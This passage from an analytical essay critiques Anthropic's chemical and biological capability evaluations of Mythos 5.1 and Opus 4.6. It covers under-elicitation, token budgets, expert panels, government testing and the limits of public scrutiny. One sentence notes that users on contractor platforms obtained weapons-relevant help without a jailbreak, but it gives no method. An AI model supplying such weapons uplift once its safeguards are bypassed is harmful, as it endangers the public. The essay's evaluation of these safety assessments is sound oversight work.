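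Cost is a questionable measure, though. The two sides were nearly equal on time. Anthropic's total spending on the model's eight attempts was also similar to the cost of one human attempt, but that doesn't answer the objection, because Anthropic's benchmarks use the average of the eight attempts, and running more attempts doesn't raise an average. Whether a bigger budget would have raised the score matters more than whether the budgets were equal, since an attacker can buy more tokens.

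Anthropic published some evidence on under-elicitation that the reviewers do not mention. In an extended version of the test, each model had two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This is consistent with under-elicitation, but the extended version added tokens, time and the earlier reports at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Running it without the reports would separate their effect from that of the extra tokens and time.

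Under-elicitation would affect the score more than the verdict. Mythos 5.1 had already passed the lower benchmark, the 75th percentile of the human participants. With more resources, its average might have passed the best human too, but Anthropic would probably still have reached the same verdict, because it relied on faults that red-teamers found, such as a lack of original ideas. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of its models. This matters more for the red teaming than for the RNA test, because a red-teamer who uses the model badly will report that the model is weak.

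### Which objections apply to Opus 4.6

The complaint about small numbers applies slightly less to Opus 4.6 in biology, where the panel had more than a dozen members. It applies more in chemistry, because Anthropic's description of that panel lists no chemists and the February report contains no chemical capability test.

The objection to the RNA test does not apply to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not use that test for it. Under-elicitation in general was also a smaller problem for February's automated tests, because the model had already passed most of them. It could still matter for the human trials, where participants had a few days to learn what Claude could do for them.

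There was some outside assessment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 for a week, and SecureBio may have reviewed the February case. But Anthropic did not publish the government's findings, and thezvi pointed out that readers have to assume those findings did not call for stronger protections.

The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic also doesn't extend to the February assessment of Opus 4.6. They applied the May definition, which is based on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Opus 4.6 is weaker than Mythos 5.1 and presumably wouldn't meet that definition either. But in February Anthropic assessed whether the model could "significantly help" a weapons team, which a model can do without replacing an expert.

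### What public readers can settle

Public documents are often enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. In February thezvi criticised Anthropic's staff survey on automated research because it asked only whether the model was more than 50% likely to be able to replace a junior researcher. METR, which had non-public material, later found the same survey weak. Readers can also find contradictions, such as the two different error counts for Opus 4.6 in the virology trial, though they can't tell which count is right.

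Some researchers study what developers disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports, including the one on Claude 4, against STREAM, a reporting framework. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess transparency and verifiability, not to evaluate the models. Such comparisons can show whether a developer has given readers enough information to examine its argument, but not whether the argument is correct.

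Readers of the public documents alone cannot find out what the government's testers saw or how the RNA scores change with a larger budget. They also cannot account for facts that Anthropic itself missed. For example, thezvi accepted the known-weapons argument partly because he believed an attacker would need a jailbreak. People on the contractor platforms did not need one, but he could not have learned this from the February report.

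Anthropic has no private records that show how many states would attempt a novel weapon or how likely such a weapon is to escape from a laboratory. Lack of access therefore puts thezvi at much less of a disadvantage when he disputes Anthropic's probabilities than when he judges its safeguards.
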